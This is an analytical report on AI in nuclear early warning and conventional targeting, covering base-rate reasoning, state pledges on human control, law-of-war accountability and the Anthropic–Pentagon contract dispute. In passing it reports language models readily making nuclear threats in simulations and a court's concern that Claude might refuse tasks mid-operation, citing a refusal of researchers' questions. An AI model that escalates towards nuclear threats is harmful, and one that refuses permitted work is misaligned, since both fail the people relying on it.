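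On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American Minuteman missiles because its sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as engine plumes. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles, and he did not report an attack. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* recounts the episode from a journal article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had. That is hard to know, since they could have waited for the ground radars, which never confirmed the missiles.

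AI might have helped most in 1983, because telling sunlight from a missile plume is an image recognition problem. But the satellites were new, so a model might have had few examples of this reflection to learn from. Petrov's reasoning also had little to do with the image. He asked what the Americans could hope to achieve with five missiles, which a plume detector does not assess.

Orlando also describes an alarm in October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The radar signals had bounced off the moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the report before NORAD told the president.

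Such a figure can be badly wrong because real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system always detects it, but also raises a false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years, the system produces 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

| Warning system | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
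|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| The original sensor, plus a second that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100 | 1 | 50% |

An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so officers should take an alarm more seriously then, but the comparison between the rows still holds. A second source of evidence helps more than a large improvement in the first, provided that the two fail for different reasons. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors provided that second source and contradicted the computers. A program that merges all the feeds into one confidence score before anyone sees them could remove this protection if a single fault affects the whole score.

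### Strategic Command's case and its critics

Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, argues for AI partly on competitive grounds. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, says the first nation to harness AI responsibly for tasks such as sensing, planning and command will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, argued for using AI in nuclear command with a person in the loop. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* see further uses for AI in speeding up decisions, delivering orders securely and managing maintenance.

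The timeline supports part of this case. If the president now gets two to three of the 22 minutes in a land-based attack, the other steps take about 19 or 20. Software that halved that time would give the president about 12 minutes. In an attack by submarine-launched missile, which leaves four minutes for all the steps, it would add a minute or two at best.

Critics doubt that faster analysis would give leaders more time. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, acknowledges that AI could identify threats more accurately, but warns that its speed could leave less time for decisions and fewer chances to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The outcome depends on procedure. The president gains ten minutes if a faster assessment lets the conference start ten minutes earlier and the deadline doesn't change, but gains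 nothing if officials come to expect an answer as soon as the options appear.

Warning software is hard to test because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train it on missile tests, space launches and simulations. They can measure how often it mistakes a space launch for an attack, but not how it would perform in a real attack, when the enemy might also jam sensors and feed it false data.

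The case for AI is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to detect, as in maintenance, network defence and a second look at raw sensor data, and weakest for giving the president a single score for the likelihood of an attack. Correll's argument about being first conflicts with the aim of reducing miscalculation, because a command racing a rival has less time to test its software.

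### A human decision on a machine's picture

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, Perimeter could in certain conditions pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, which would mean that a person still took the final step.

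Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable, because an enemy may expect a leader, but not a computer, to back down at the last moment. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. Fakti.bg reports that when the threat was automated, citizens were over 13 per cent more likely to expect nuclear use, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. If half of about 100 politicians read each version, the second result is a difference of only four or five people, which could easily be due to chance.

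A promise of human control over nuclear weapons addresses machines that launch by themselves, but it does much less about software that shapes what the decision-maker sees. If a president has three minutes, a screen reading "attack confirmed, 99.9 per cent" and three ranked options, the government has kept its promise as long as the president alone decides. But a program produced the certainty figure and may have left out a fourth option, waiting for radar data. If a language model drafted the options, they could also be skewed towards nuclear threats, which such models have readily made in simulations.

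Perimeter's operator would formally have had complete control, but would have been in an even weaker position, cut off in a bunker with little information except the system's signal that the leadership was dead.

### When conventional targeting reaches nuclear forces

Software with no nuclear role can also put pressure on nuclear forces, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment and bases. The satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also detect shorter-range ones. Some communications satellites carry both conventional and nuclear orders. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, and many bomber bases serve both forces.

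A targeting program may rank a radar highly because it guides the enemy's air defences, without any record that the radar also warns of nuclear attack. If the attacker hit 1,000 targets on the first day of a war and 1 per cent of them had such an unrecorded role, the victim would see ten parts of its nuclear warning system fail that day and might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Slower targeting would eventually hit the same sites, but it would leave days for someone to notice the pattern or for the two governments to talk.

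Ukraine's attacks on Russia are a partial test of whether conventional strikes on nuclear forces lead to nuclear use. Ukrainian drones hit Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and, in June 2025, bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear force but had also been used for conventional strikes. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as grounds for using them. These were a few separate raids by a country without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how a country would respond to a large, fast campaign by the United States or China.

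Surveillance raises a related danger, because a program that finds mobile launchers for a conventional strike will also find nuclear ones, which gives their owner a reason to fire before losing them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, considers whether future AI could find submarines underwater. If it did, a president could no longer count on the submarines that now make it safe to wait before launching.

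A commander who wanted to avoid such strikes could have staff mark every site with a possible nuclear role and require a senior officer to approve attacks on it. The software would easily enforce this rule, but identifying the sites would be harder because governments hide which ones have nuclear roles.

### What governments have promised

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said in some form that people should keep control, but their statements vary a good deal in scope.

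| Date | Who | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
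| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Speech at the UN |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Military decisions that involve AI | Account by an American official |

The three Western powers made the broadest promise, because the word "informing" extends it to warning and planning, at least where these are critical. The 2022 American nuclear review used similar language, promising a human "in the loop". Britain's separate statement that year promised human political control of its weapons at all times, which is closer to a promise about launch. These documents don't define "critical" or specify how much a person must know or do to count as involved, so a government could argue that having an officer click "accept" on a merged warning is enough.

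The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). It would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but it leaves both countries free to automate warning, target planning and the movement of missiles.

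Presidents Donald Trump and Xi seemed to go further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more vaguely, as wanting AI to remain "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". In September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. It may prove more useful than the understanding on military AI if officials can reach each other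 through it during a false alarm.

American law adds little. The defence act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. That policy covers the president's order but not the warning that leads to it. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on autonomous nuclear launches never became law. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while respecting the chain of command, and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

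The broadest text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight over the whole command system, including any part that uses AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. Its preamble mentions malfunctions, automation bias and shorter response times. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

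The British and French votes are odd because their own promise is almost as broad. The two countries may have objected to the resolution's request for published policies or to its emphasis on abolishing nuclear weapons. They do not seem to oppose UN discussion of military AI, since neither voted against or abstained on a companion resolution, which passed with 167 votes in favor, five against and five abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions. On the companion resolution, the American delegation objected to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

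India has since shifted slightly. In October 2026 its delegate told a UN committee that people should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is again the narrow version of human control, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had stayed away from the conference, as Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026) reports.

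No government can inspect another's warning software, so a broader promise would be hard to verify, but states could exchange procedures without revealing any code. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, summarises Strategic Command's instructions for avoiding and managing errors in early warning. He proposes that nuclear-armed states share such documents as a minimum first step. Each could tell the others, for example, whether its officers must see satellite and radar data separately before they report an attack.

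## Who answers for a strike: law, military rules and suppliers' contracts

The promises about nuclear weapons are mostly political statements, but binding law governs conventional strikes. That law is older than targeting software and places duties on the people who plan and approve attacks and on the states they serve.

### Three duties and a presumption

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify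 the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Under the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not serving a military purpose. The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the person was a combatant. A high score from a program like Lavender does not by itself settle whether that belief is reasonable.

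Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, still binds these three. The United States and Israel accept the three duties as customary law, though they dispute some of the Protocol's wording. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies the duty to verify targets to the war in Iran on this basis.

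The presumption of civilian status is less settled. Until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its law-of-war manual that the presumption was customary law. It then revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army must have thoroughly verified information before a targeted killing, check carefully when in doubt and investigate afterwards. An Israeli officer has described 20-second checks in Gaza, which are hard to reconcile with that ruling.

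### Feasible at whose pace?

Britain and several other states define "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This lets a commander check less thoroughly when the target is a launcher about to fire than when it is a warehouse. The definition is less clear when the attacker created the time pressure.

On a lenient reading, a court would judge officers by what they could do in the minutes they had. On a stricter reading, the duty also covers the senior commanders who decided how many targets to strike on the first day. The stricter reading is more convincing, because otherwise a commander could shrink the duty by setting an earlier deadline. But surprise has military value, so the law can't require commanders to allow unlimited time.

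Suppose 400 of the opening day's targets are buildings with old files, and one file in 200 is wrong. Striking all 400 without checking them would hit about two civilian sites. If a further day of checking would find three quarters of the errors, the commander has to weigh that against the military advantage lost by waiting, which is usually close to nothing for a storehouse.

Software can also raise the standard for checking targets. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing wrote that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. If a program can compare a recent image with an old one in seconds, it is hard to argue that this check is impracticable.

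### Five possible defendants

Suppose the warehouse from the start of this account became a clinic years ago, but nobody updated the record, which still lists it as a rocket store. The software ranks the building highly as a target, an analyst accepts the label, a commander approves the strike and a missile kills 20 people.

For individuals, much depends on what they intended or knew (the mental element). Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations committed deliberately or recklessly, and the Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is stricter and normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Ordinary carelessness is not enough under either standard.

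| Who | What someone must prove | Where the proof tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | A person had a duty to correct the record and neglected it; for a war crime, intent or recklessness | Many people reviewed the record and none knew of the planned strike |
| Developer | A defect caused the deaths; for complicity, knowing help with a crime | The software worked as ordered, and US law protects military contractors |
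| Operator | The analyst knew the building was civilian or ignored clear signs | The analyst believed the label |
| Commander | Criminal intent, or failure to stop or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | The subordinates made an honest mistake, so there was no crime to stop |
| State | Its forces broke the law of war | The evidence is secret and no court has jurisdiction |

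Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because US law bars suits against the government over combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the companies. A family that sued the maker of targeting software in an American court would face the same obstacle.

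People who act on bad information can also escape criminal responsibility. The prosecutor's committee concluded that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were not responsible for the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be charged because another agency had misinformed them. Military discipline covers more conduct, since American service members can be punished for negligent dereliction of duty. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found breaches of the law of war but no war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

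Known error rates complicate the defence of honest mistake. Suppose 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong. An officer who approves one name can say that the person was probably a militant. But after approving 50, the officer can be 99.5 per cent certain that at least one person is not a militant, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995). Whether this counts as knowledge under the ICC's statute may depend on whether judges look at each attack or at the whole list.

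State responsibility is the broadest of the five, because a state answers for everything its armed forces do, even against orders. A claimant must show that the forces broke a rule, such as by skipping a feasible check, but doesn't have to prove that any particular officer had criminal intent. Human Rights Watch says that a government responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation. In practice, payment usually comes through negotiation. In 1996, for example, the United States settled a case before the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability.

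### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour, so nobody may be responsible for some of its actions. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, adding that punishing the machine would be meaningless.

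The usual answer is that commanders and states remain responsible for the tools they choose, and that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do shouldn't use it near civilians. This argument is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, since a person approves each strike and can ask for more evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) accepts that existing law keeps responsibility with people, but warns that flawed data, operator error and poor oversight can combine to make that responsibility much harder to assign.

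For decision support, the accountability gap is mostly a lack of proof and remedy. Five people may each be slightly careless and together cause a disaster, yet none of them will be criminally liable under the law of war. That was already true of the strikes in Belgrade and Kunduz. Software makes it more common if it spreads the judgement across more people and increases the number of strikes. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a system of "war torts", in which states would pay for serious violations without proof of individual fault. It would compensate victims of careless targeting, but states would have to agree to be sued.

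### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The main American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its strictest step, a review by senior officials, applies to weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. A program that recommends a building as a target for an officer to approve is not a weapon in this sense, so the review does not apply to it.

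UN talks in Geneva have a similar focus. Government experts have met there since 2017 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and their draft text concerns systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A practical reason is that a weapon that fires by itself is easier to define than bad advice. But Lavender and Maven have influenced far more strikes than such drafts would ever have covered.

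CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Maven under the directive, but the definition would need limits to avoid also covering a spreadsheet that lists the next day's tankers.

Legal reviews of new weapons face the same uncertainty. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges parties to examine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Software that decides which people staff will consider for attack could reasonably count as a method of warfare, while a program that only displays maps probably wouldn't. Reviewers usually assess whether a weapon's normal use is lawful, but for decision support the answer depends on the settings. Using Lavender with a high threshold and an hour of checking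 is a very different method from using it with a low threshold and 20 seconds of checking. A useful review would therefore have to specify the settings and be repeated when they change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, asked states in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Its advice on decision support is less precise. It recommends that these systems support human judgement rather than replace it, that users understand the systems' limits, and that the process run at human speed where necessary. The last recommendation conflicts with the main reason armed forces buy the software, which is to make decisions faster.

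In February 2026 Spain hosted a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 non-binding principles, which included human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them. Support for even voluntary rules had weakened since the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, when about 60 countries endorsed that summit's document.

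### What Congress has proposed

American legislators have gone further than the diplomats. Just Security compares six Senate bills from 2026.

| Sponsors | Provisions most relevant to decision support |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life; categories based on how much human judgement a use requires |
| Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with realistic civilian presence |
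| Slotkin | Bans on three uses, but almost nothing on advice |
| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs; audit mechanisms |
| Kelly | Retention of records on targeting decisions |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills and performance |

The Senate's draft of the annual defence act borrows from several of them. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and requires "ultimate human responsibility", including the ability to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force. Staff would learn to question and override AI outputs, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft also endorses autonomous weapons and urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

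The House draft would extend the directive's policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that he supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the controls as the software improved.

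Neither draft had become law by mid-November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the act together with the defence budget. The previous year's act is in force, but it deals more with management. It requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The proposals' largest omission is pace. Just Security notes that none of them specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs, and that AI used early in target development may fall outside them because a person still makes the last decision. An officer who approves 300 strikes in a shift could satisfy most of the clauses on human authority.

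Existing policy also shows that principles achieve little without staff to apply them. The Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 positions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

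### "Any lawful use"

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth set out to make the military an "AI-first" force. He gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment (AI not fully behaving as intended).

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, both of which the company considered unsafe. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not decide which operations are acceptable.

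Claude's work in Maven was mostly decision support for officers who approved the strikes, and neither limit covered that support. The dispute was about what such work might lead to and who could forbid it.

On 27 February, a day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign because the model was deeply embedded in its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

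| Date in 2026 | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on four of five claims | |
| 25 September | | A panel rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but called the wider measures "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The Washington panel did not dispute her findings about motive but held that the other statute does not require a bad motive. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation. Their evidence included a case in which the model had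 declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't cover the rest of the government (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

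Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI's agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so the limit changes whenever the department changes its policy. Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to all lawful use. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a June court filing that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

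The June presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also strengthened the government's position with suppliers. Agencies must ensure that nobody without approval can "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains.

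### What a supplier can enforce

A supplier can enforce a limit on how its model is used by writing the limit into the contract, training the model to refuse, or keeping some control after delivery.

A supplier can enforce a contract clause only if it learns of a breach. On a classified network, the customer holds the logs and decides who sees them. Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, so he could hardly have known whether the military was complying with a narrower restriction. Even if the supplier proved a breach, the result would usually be damages or the end of the contract, long after the strike.

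Trained refusals need no access to the network because they are part of the model. They work best against explicit requests. A model might refuse to control a drone that attacks people without approval, but if it is asked to rank 40 sets of coordinates, it cannot reliably determine whether the list will go to an officer or a launcher. If developers make it refuse whenever it is unsure, it becomes useless for lawful work and may fail at a dangerous moment, as the Washington panel feared.

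Control after delivery is the weakest of the three on a closed network. Lin found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to models in national security systems. The two courts' findings on this point are compatible, because a company can build restrictions into the next version even if it cannot change the one already installed. OpenAI says it keeps its models in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances. This should let it see more, but those staff would still depend on the Pentagon for information about the operation.

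A supplier can decline to build something, make some uses harder or refuse to renew a contract, but it can't verify that a person examined a target. It loses what influence it has when a competitor accepts the terms it refused. Legal limits would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and an inspector with a security clearance could check compliance.

### What an investigator would need

Investigators can assign responsibility only if somebody has kept the evidence. Several of the Senate bills call for records, but Just Security finds little guidance in them on what information would let someone reconstruct a decision. The Pentagon has more specific rules for software, though a record of a strike would need to include more than they require. Its September 2026 rules tell teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon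 CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Version and date of each piece of data on the target | What staff could have known, and who had failed to correct it |
| Version of the software, with its thresholds and other settings | Whether the program worked as intended, and who chose the settings |
| The ranking, summary and options each person saw | Whether the software left out or buried something important |
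| Every warning, who received it and who dismissed it | Whether a commander knew of the risk |
| Time each reviewer spent and sources they opened | Whether the review was more than a formality |
| Changes and rejections by the approver | Whether the approver exercised independent judgement |

The system must save each output when it is produced, because running a language model again later may not reproduce it. The models in the nuclear benchmark often gave different answers to the same question. The system should also keep the proposals that officers rejected, since these help show whether an officer was reading them. An officer who approved 300 targets and rejected 60 probably was, while one who approved all 360 may not have been.

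Review time is the easiest of these measures to misread. A file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer answers the telephone, and an experienced analyst may need only two minutes to recognise a missile battery. A log of the images and reports each reviewer opened is better evidence, especially if it shows that all five reviewers relied on the same old entry.

These records are small enough to keep. If each target took 50 megabytes, the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would fill 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Secrecy and self-protection are more serious obstacles. Commands have a reason to keep a log of dismissed warnings incomplete, because it could prove that a commander knew something investigators could otherwise only claim the commander should have known. An inspector outside the operational command should therefore receive a copy automatically, before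 anyone knows which strikes will need investigating.
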